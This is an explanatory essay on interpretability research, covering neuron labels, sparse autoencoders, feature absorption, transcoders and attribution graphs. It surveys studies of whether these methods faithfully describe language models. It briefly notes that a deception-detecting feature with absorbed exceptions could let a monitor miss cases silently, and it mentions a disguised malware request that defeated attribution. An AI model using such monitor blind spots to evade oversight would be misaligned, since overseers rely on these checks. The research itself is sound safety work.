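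The top sentences for coordinate 221 from the question site Quora were questions about what a song means. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event. Those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who used only one collection would have found a clear label that did not fit the other two.

To find out how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single coordinates, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not just imagining patterns. They also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, so a clear pattern is no evidence that the network uses the direction. Across four collections, each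 coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the sentences that lie close together differ from one collection to another.

Coordinates did no better than random directions, which is unsurprising because a single coordinate of such a vector has no special status. Some directions did have a meaning that held across collections of text. In sentences from novels, 27% of the pairs of a coordinate and a word showed a steady trend, meaning that the word became more or less common as the coordinate rose. Only 7.4% showed a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers recommend testing every label on several collections.

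### The case for sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they learn their directions instead of taking them as given. Many of the resulting features are much easier to interpret than neurons. Early work on small transformers found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and later teams applied the method to larger models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

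Many features also change what a model writes. In 2024, Anthropic researchers strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The researchers had labelled the feature from the texts and images that activate it, and the label correctly predicted the effect of amplifying it. Nobody tested the labels for coordinate 221 this way. Prompting usually steers models better than features do, which makes features less useful as tools but doesn't show that their labels are wrong.

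It is still unclear how well such examples represent the tens of thousands of features in a typical dictionary, which are too many for anyone to read.

### How language models grade labels

Researchers therefore have language models write the labels and grade them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. A second model then gets the description and 100 texts, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. It predicts which texts activate the feature, and its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score.

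This method is called *detection*. In a variant called *fuzzing*, the grader sees texts with some words marked and uses the label to judge whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing can expose a label that gives the right topic but the wrong words.

Detection tests are easy to pass when the comparison texts are random. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "insulin", and its label is "medicine". All 50 activating texts fit the label. If three of the 50 random texts are also about medicine, the grader wrongly predicts that the feature responds to them, and the label still scores 97%. Medical texts that don't mention insulin would show that the label is far too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a description as well supported only after it has passed tests with such near misses.

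In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for finding bad labels and tried it on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, each labelled by three language models. One feature responded to words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded to "state". Each label fitted its own feature. Only an expert who read the two labels side by side noticed that the first feature covers every "sta" word except "state", which is an arbitrary exception.

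Some features with no coherent meaning also scored well. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by score alone, 58% of those that respond to an incoherent mixture of texts were classed as well explained. Three interpretability researchers also each judged some of the features, and the tool extended each researcher's judgements to the rest. This method correctly identified 67% to 87% of the incoherent features, compared with 10% when sorting by score alone. But sorting by score correctly identified more of the well-explained features, 84% compared with 55% to 75%.

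These percentages depend on a reference set of 233 features that one of the tool's developers labelled with help from a language model, so they measure agreement with one person's judgement. Labels can still be inaccurate when several models write them. For one feature, the labels converged on "careful examination of records", but an expert who checked the source material found several texts that did not fit.

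### Dictionaries with random parts

Even a correct label may describe something the autoencoder hardly had to learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this in two ways. In the first, the researchers made artificial activations from known features, so they could compare those features with what the autoencoders learned. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. The autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

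The reconstructions from all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and almost all of those were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, and the other three recovered almost none while still explaining about two thirds of the variance.

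TopK's success shows that autoencoders can find the right features in favourable conditions. But in another artificial test, with 128 features, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active features it allowed rose from 20 to 50. Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real model. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, because a trained network doesn't necessarily arrange its features at random. But the experiment shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence of having found the right features.

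In the second test, the researchers trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and prevented some from learning properly. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. One version had its decoder fixed at random directions, and another had its encoder fixed at random values. In a third, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

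The third version scored 0.87 on interpretability, and a normal autoencoder scored 0.90. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on three other measures. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test. The editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still write that people there speak French.

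| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No handicapped version matches the normal one on every test. The fixed decoder comes closest on probing but is poor at editing. It may do well on probing because it has 73,728 features, and some of these will track almost any property by chance. The researchers also drew its directions to match the overall spread of the model's real activations, so the directions were not completely random.

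The version that matches normal training on editing had more freedom than "close to random" suggests. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point r and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature f at right angles to r:

```
w = 0.8 r + 0.6 f
```

Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.6 is a strong sign of learning. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of up to about 0.31 with f, editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64.

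Normal training explained significantly more variance in every model and layer they compared, and did significantly better on probing and editing about two thirds of the time, so the features are not random. But a score of 0.90 means much less when a severely restricted autoencoder gets 0.87. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as a rejection of autoencoders.

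### Features of an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the autoencoders. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Then they trained autoencoders on the activations and had a language model label and grade 100 features from each autoencoder.

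In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the input held no consistent information about which token was present.

The control suggests that random networks score so well because they still pass on information about the current token. If a feature is active only on "the", then "the word 'the'" is an accurate label and easy to grade, although training contributed nothing to it. The autoencoder arguably describes the random network correctly, but a high score is not evidence that the network learned a concept.

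Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from randomised networks by measuring the range of tokens that features respond to. This range widens in the deeper layers of trained networks, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but not in randomised networks. The researchers also note that label scores did distinguish trained from random networks in an earlier study of one-layer transformers, and that autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They conclude only that average label scores cannot show that autoencoders succeed on trained models, not that autoencoders fail on them.

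### Absorption

A feature can have a good label, a high score and a real effect on the model, and still fail to activate where the label implies it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption*, where they asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of various words and looked for features that track the letter.

One feature in an early layer seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". Instead, a feature that responds to variants of "short" was active. Its direction contains a small part of the "starts with S" direction, and it is so active on "short" that it adds about as much of that direction as the main S feature does on other S words.

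Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than ablating any other feature did. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. So on this word, the model gets the first letter from a feature that no one would have labelled as being about letters. Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

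The sparsity penalty causes it. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that the activation for "short" is their sum. An autoencoder can rebuild this in two ways:

```
two features:   1 × (S) + 1 × (short)          penalty 2
one feature:    1.41 × (S and short combined)  penalty 1.41
```

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty and only one active feature. The second works because "short" always starts with S. An autoencoder trained on artificial data with four features that occurred independently recovered all four. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared.

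They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and conclude that changing the size or sparsity won't solve it. If a feature for deception had absorbed exceptions, a monitor based on it would miss those cases without any indication that it had. Label scores are unlikely to reveal the gap, because 50 random texts will seldom include the word "short" in the right place.

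Some researchers have responded by redesigning the autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe autoencoders that learn nested dictionaries, from coarse to fine, and others in which a specific feature can be active only if the corresponding general feature is. *Tree SAE* (2026) also tries to learn a hierarchy, and uses the first-letter task to measure how much absorption remains. A monitor could also use an ordinary linear probe. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues found that no autoencoder's best feature for a letter detected it as well as a probe trained to do so.

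### Bigger dictionaries and repeated runs

Features can divide in less harmful ways. In another dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both features are still easy to recognise after this kind of *feature splitting*.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries capture information that smaller ones miss, as well as splitting features more finely, so researchers can't treat them as just more detailed versions of the same list. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For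 example, the dictionary with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure" that is unlike any feature in the dictionary with 768.

Other features in the larger dictionaries were combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary with nine features can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty favours the larger dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

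Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

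The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts may leave out something specific to Einstein, and the network may still have an Einstein feature. But the results are evidence against the hope that a large enough dictionary will be complete and have only indivisible features. Leask and colleagues still think autoencoders may be useful, and recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

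Two dictionaries of the same size can differ as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% were shared, and 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B.

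Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The most similar feature in another run responded to fragments of longer words. A single run therefore misses many interpretable features that another run would find.

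The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older ReLU design, with smaller dictionaries and with longer training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. These are the shares of features that matched in Gemma 2 2B, by the same 0.7 standard:

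| Training tokens | BatchTopK design | ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the full-data autoencoder, and label scores did not rise consistently with more data. These measures alone would not have shown that 98% of the BatchTopK features failed to match. The shares of matching features might have been even lower with different starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two autoencoders had started from the same weights.

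Defenders can answer these results with a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, which found that the features that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. Groups of these features also span nearly the same small subspaces each time. For example, two runs may learn different pairs of directions that span the same plane in activation space. In that case, the autoencoder has found something real about the network, but the labels on the individual directions are partly arbitrary.

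Another approach is to compare features by their effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches features from two sparse autoencoder runs on the vision model DINOv2 and tests whether ablating either one has the same effect. The share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11. It is still unknown whether pairs that pass would also get the same label.

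### Predicting, steering and mediating

Much of the disagreement about autoencoders comes from conflating different claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, let researchers steer the sentiment of what a model writes, or be something the model itself uses to classify sentiment.

In the spelling example, the S feature predicts the first letter fairly well across many words. But it is inactive on "short", so the model cannot be using it to identify that word's first letter. The "short" feature mediates the answer there, although it would be useless as a general detector of words that start with S. A low score on a detection test therefore does not show that a feature plays no part in the model's computation.

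Successful steering does not establish mediation either. Steering along a direction can change an answer that the network normally computes without using that direction, as in the three-coordinate example with Ann and Bob. Establishing mediation requires intervening on the network's ordinary computation.

Such interventions have a complication of their own, because an autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly. Suppose that researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction, minus one feature, and the model's accuracy falls by ten points. If the reconstruction with all its features already costs eight points, the feature may account for only two. The remedy is to change only the part of the activation that the feature contributes:

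```
new activation = old activation + W_dec (z_new − z_old)
```

Everything the autoencoder failed to capture then stays in place. Chanin and colleagues took this precaution, so their evidence about "short" is stronger than evidence from a plain substitution.

As with the emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Golden Gate Bridge experiment is much better evidence that the feature can steer the model than that it mediates the model's usual behavior. Removing the feature when it is active at its normal strength would test mediation better, but absorption could complicate the result. If the model still recommended the bridge to tourists, a more specific feature, perhaps one for tourist attractions in California, might have absorbed the bridge feature's role in that context.

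## Do sparse replacement models take the same steps as the network?

A complete list of accurately labelled features would not explain how a network computes one feature from another. Transcoders make these connections easier to trace than sparse autoencoders do. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one autoencoder feature affects another through an MLP, whose nonlinear neurons make the strength of the connection depend on the rest of the input.

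But researchers who switch to transcoders rely on a model of the layer's computation that may be wrong. Olah admits that in 2024 he underestimated how radical this change was. Transcoders do fairly well in one case where researchers know the right answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer whose MLP outputs are, by design, sums of a few known vectors. The directions a transcoder learned matched these vectors better than an autoencoder's did, with an average cosine similarity 53% higher. Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary language model, so researchers have to check transcoders there in other ways.

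### Reading an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a model's MLPs at once. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

```
ŷ_L = sum over layers l up to L of  D(l→L) a_l

a_l     = activations of the features that read at layer l
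D(l→L)  = the directions in which those features write at layer L
ŷ_L     = the predicted output of the MLP at layer L
```

The researchers chose a cross-layer transcoder because neighbouring layers often repeat one another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. For a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

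The resulting replacement model is only a rough copy. For a small 18-layer language model, a replacement with ten million features had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Easier prompts can give much higher agreement. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement model of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B on the study's own prompts.

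To explain the answer to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for that prompt. They fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values in the original model. At each layer and token, they also add a constant equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

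With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

```
input to feature t = sum over earlier nodes s of  a_s × w(s→t)
```

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.5 to that feature. An *attribution graph* shows each contribution as an arrow. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the corrections (called *error nodes*) and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the nodes and arrows that most influence the answer. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.

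### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model produced "Austin". It might have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it might have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

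The attribution graph contains both routes. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital groups together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has arrows directly from the Dallas features to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues interpret these arrows as a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

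After settling on the labels and groups, the researchers tested the graph on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features, with little change to the Texas features. When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

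They then inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features found in a similar prompt about Oakland. The model output "Sacramento". They could also change the output with features for places that are not US states, though some of these swaps required stronger activations.

The California swap is the best evidence for the two-step route. If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state to California would not have produced that state's capital. The effects of one group of features on the next are less informative because, as Ameisen and colleagues explain, their procedure almost guarantees the direct effects shown by the arrows when attention is fixed. The real test is whether the effects continue through further steps to the answer.

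To inhibit a group, the researchers set its features to a negative multiple of their original values, because just setting them to zero often changed the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. If so, the Dallas experiment is evidence for a Texas step, but it doesn't show that the labelled features account for all of it.

A description can seem right overall and still get a detailed prediction wrong. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

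### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues found attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports that other groups have reproduced many of the original findings, although these reproductions also have some missing pieces.

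Some graphs fail because the method treats attention as given. When the model chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter of the marked option, but not how it recognised the right date. Later work by Kamath and colleagues on concordance and induction heads partly fills this gap. Other graphs fail because they contain too many error nodes. When a request for malware was disguised with odd capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

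Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so they can also omit a feature whose suppression affected the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default but are suppressed when the model recognises a famous name, which helps explain why it then answers.

In a more systematic test on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. The graphs are much better than guesswork at identifying which features affect which.

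In another test, the researchers made the same changes to the original model and the corrected replacement model, then compared the effects on later layers. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the errors grew considerably with each further layer. Transcoders with larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but, if anything, did slightly worse on this test. Better reconstruction therefore does not reliably make a transcoder's steps more like the network's.

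### A memory the network does not have

Olah's small example shows how a transcoder can make the right predictions by the wrong steps. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

```
abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
```

For x = −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Olah trained transcoders on inputs in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. By default, the transcoders learned almost exactly the network's own features.

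Olah then added many copies of one input, p, whose first three numbers are 1 and the rest 0, to the training data. This time the transcoder learned a feature that recognised p as a whole and produced the correct output for it. The transcoder had memorised p, whereas the network processes it one number at a time, like any other input.

The sparsity penalty explains why. On p, the network's method uses three active features, one for each 1, while the memory uses only one. Olah's penalty is close to a count of active features, so the memory incurs a smaller penalty, but it is worth learning only if p occurs often enough. When Olah varied how often p was repeated and how strong the penalty was, the product of the two determined whether memory features appeared. When p made up 5% of the data, a memory had formed, and the features for the first three numbers had shifted so that they no longer responded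 to p.

Measuring the transcoder's accuracy on p would not reveal the problem, but a small change to the input would. Suppose the memory feature computes m = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) and writes m to each of the first three outputs:

| First three inputs | Network | Memory feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

In the network, lowering the first input affects only the first output. In the memory, it affects all three. The *Jacobian* records these local slopes, that is, how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers near p, the two Jacobians are:

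```
network         memory feature

1  0  0            1  1  1
0  1  0            1  1  1
0  0  1            1  1  1
```

Olah proposes *Jacobian matching*, which adds the squared difference between the two tables to the transcoder's training loss. Here the squared difference is 6, because six entries are 1 instead of 0. Calculating full Jacobians for a large layer would take a lot of compute, but one can estimate the difference by nudging the input in random directions and comparing how the outputs change. In the example, Jacobian matching removed the memory feature, although the features for the three repeated numbers were still slightly shifted.

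Olah points out that, even with this remedy, a transcoder could match the slopes by adding barely active features with large weights, which change the slopes a lot but add little to the penalty. A penalty closer to a count of active features discourages this. Olah also notes that a perfect match may not be desirable. If a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, its Jacobian will contain small slopes for those other things. A transcoder that matched every slope would reproduce this interference, which researchers would rather leave out.

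Memory features can be accurate, because language models probably memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should have features for those texts. But a researcher cannot tell from the feature alone whether the network memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

### Slopes in language models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared these slopes in real models. In a later layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from *neuron features*, the paper's term for transcoder features that read and write in almost the same directions as a single neuron. The neuron features alone also scored 0.3, while the other features alone scored about 0.05.

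Superposition might explain why the score is below 1, but a feature that captured a computation shared by several neurons should still improve the match. The other features hardly improved it. They were also less likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In one common design, many of them stayed close to their random starting directions.

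Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from the 50 or so most active neurons in each layer. Without adjustment, these did worse than transcoders, as Ameisen and colleagues had found for neurons. With a linear correction trained for each layer's output, the neurons reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

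The case for neurons is also limited, because their strongest activations are often easy to interpret but their weaker ones are more mixed. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase in 76% of cases, compared with almost none for the neuron. Transcoders can therefore isolate concepts that single neurons do not, but the MLP may not compute those concepts as separate steps.

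The slope test covers only small changes around ordinary inputs, so two layers could pass it and still respond differently to a large intervention. It also compares one layer at a time, so it would miss one way a cross-layer transcoder can go wrong.

### A skipped step

In the Copenhagen example, Ameisen and colleagues found that with ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. The simpler cross-layer graph did not show this exchange. They acknowledge that if this exchange also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

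*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, examines this danger in a network that the researchers built by hand. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). In other words, it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d:

```
first layer:     e = ReLU(a − b − 1)     f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
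                 g = ReLU(c − d − 1)     h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

second layer:    i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)
```

If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The other pair works the same way, and i is 1 when the two values in each pair differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so it is easy to see which values each layer uses.

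The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using only eight first-layer features, and its second-layer features were never active. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the outputs of both layers directly. The other four detected a matching pair and cancelled the corresponding first-layer outputs. An ordinary transcoder for each layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but its second layer used e, f, g and h as inputs, as the network does.

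The cross-layer transcoder had turned a two-step computation into a lookup table. We can write a simpler version of that table for the final answer:

```
i = sum of the four features  ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)
```

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the feature with two plus signs gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the other three give 0. Each of the other three true inputs activates its own feature, and the 12 false inputs activate none. The table gives the right answer for all 16 inputs without computing whether either pair differs.

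The network and the lookup table respond differently to an intervention. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1. If we set e to 0 before the second layer reads it, the network's answer changes to ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The lookup table uses only the original inputs, so it wrongly predicts that the answer will stay at 1.

### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

In Anthropic's design, the sparsity penalty for a feature depends on its activation multiplied by the length of one long vector, made by joining the vectors the feature writes at each layer. This length grows more slowly than the number of layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 at each of 16 layers has a combined length of 4, whereas 16 separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 16. Some transcoders instead allow a fixed number of active features and have no penalty on length, so a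 feature can write to more layers without being penalized for it.

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), a transcoder has to produce 1 for e, g and i. If every activation is 1, the costs are:

| Active features | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three features, for e, g and i separately | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Two features, one for e and g together and one for i | 1.41 + 1 = 2.41 |
| One feature that writes all three | 1.73 |

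On the one kind of input compared here, the solution that skips the second step has the lowest training loss. Over all 16 inputs, however, copying the network's own five neurons would require an average of only 1.25 active features, if constant terms supplied the outputs when nothing was active. The cross-layer transcoder that the researchers describe in most detail uses about two. They also rescaled the outputs before training, which changes the loss. The example therefore shows that training can produce the shortcut, but not that the shortcut always has the lowest loss overall.

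The researchers suggest measuring the length separately for each layer and adding the results. The single feature in the table would then have a penalty of 1.41 + 1 = 2.41, the same as two features. But someone who tried a change of this kind on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. This may be partly because Anthropic's penalty also levels off as a feature writes more, so one feature that writes a lot can still have a smaller penalty than two that write less.

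Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

The researchers looked for the same bias in GPT-2 small by training cross-layer and ordinary transcoders on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The ordinary transcoders, also trained jointly, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. The imbalance is therefore unlikely to come only from the structure of GPT-2's activations.

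The researchers measured how much the features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B contributed to the most likely next token. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers, whereas with ordinary transcoders it built up steadily through the network. They describe using 60 prompts (memorised texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet), but their caption for the results gives 45.

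Both results fit the theory, but a cross-layer transcoder should favour early layers to some extent even when it works as intended. If the network carries a Copenhagen feature unchanged through ten layers, a single feature in the first of them is a reasonable summary, and the method attributes its later effects to that layer. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from two different teams, so other differences in training may have contributed.

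Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in two public cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers bore less resemblance to any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. This might be a sign of unfaithful shortcuts, but a feature that correctly combines the work of neurons in several layers would also tend to resemble each of them less.

The most detailed case concerns the MIT licence, a short legal text that appears in many software projects. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% confidence. The two kinds of transcoder lead to different explanations. With ordinary transcoders, the prediction comes mainly from two groups of features, one for words related to selling and one for lists of present-tense verbs. Memorisation may also contribute through a few direct connections from words in the licence. With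 cross-layer transcoders, the "sell" features connect mostly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the whole phrase.

The verb features also respond to lists of present-tense verbs outside the licence. They were active in the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists, and in none of 20 prompts without them. Inhibiting the features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The researchers found no matching group of features in the cross-layer transcoder.

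This makes it likely that the cross-layer graph leaves out a general grammatical step. It does not settle how much the model relies on memory, because nobody knows the true circuit. The researchers admit that the cross-layer transcoder may be right about the licence and that the ordinary transcoders may have added a step. Olah's example is a reason to take both this possibility and its opposite seriously, because a transcoder might form its own memory of a licence that occurs very often in the training data.

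If cross-layer transcoders tend to skip steps, we should be more confident in the route from Dallas to Austin through Texas than in the direct one. Skipping would make a Texas step less likely to appear, so it cannot easily explain why one did, and the California swap supports that step independently. But a skipped step could also produce the direct arrows from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers propose a more direct test for such cases. Blocking an intermediate result should destroy the behaviour if a later layer uses that result, but when several layers only repeat and strengthen one feature, the behaviour should survive blocking the connection between two of them. The test is easy to run in the hand-built network, where each value has its own direction. In a language model, researchers first have to find the intermediate result, which the transcoder may have left out.

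### Do the steps matter if the predictions are right?

One critic asked for inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the hand-built network give different answers, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The critic considered an explanation with the wrong steps a problem only when it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, thought the test worthwhile but replied that faithfulness requires more than matching answers. Two programs can multiply whole numbers by different methods, such as repeated addition and long multiplication, and still agree on every pair. The critic did not object to this definition of faithfulness but still cared only about wrong predictions.

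The simplified lookup table for the hand-built network shows that new inputs can be a weak test. The table agrees with the network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions. They differ only outside that range, as with (2, −1, 1, 1), where the network outputs 1 and the table outputs 0. The trained transcoder might fail sooner, but a researcher who tried a few fractions could easily have concluded that a one-step explanation like this table was correct.

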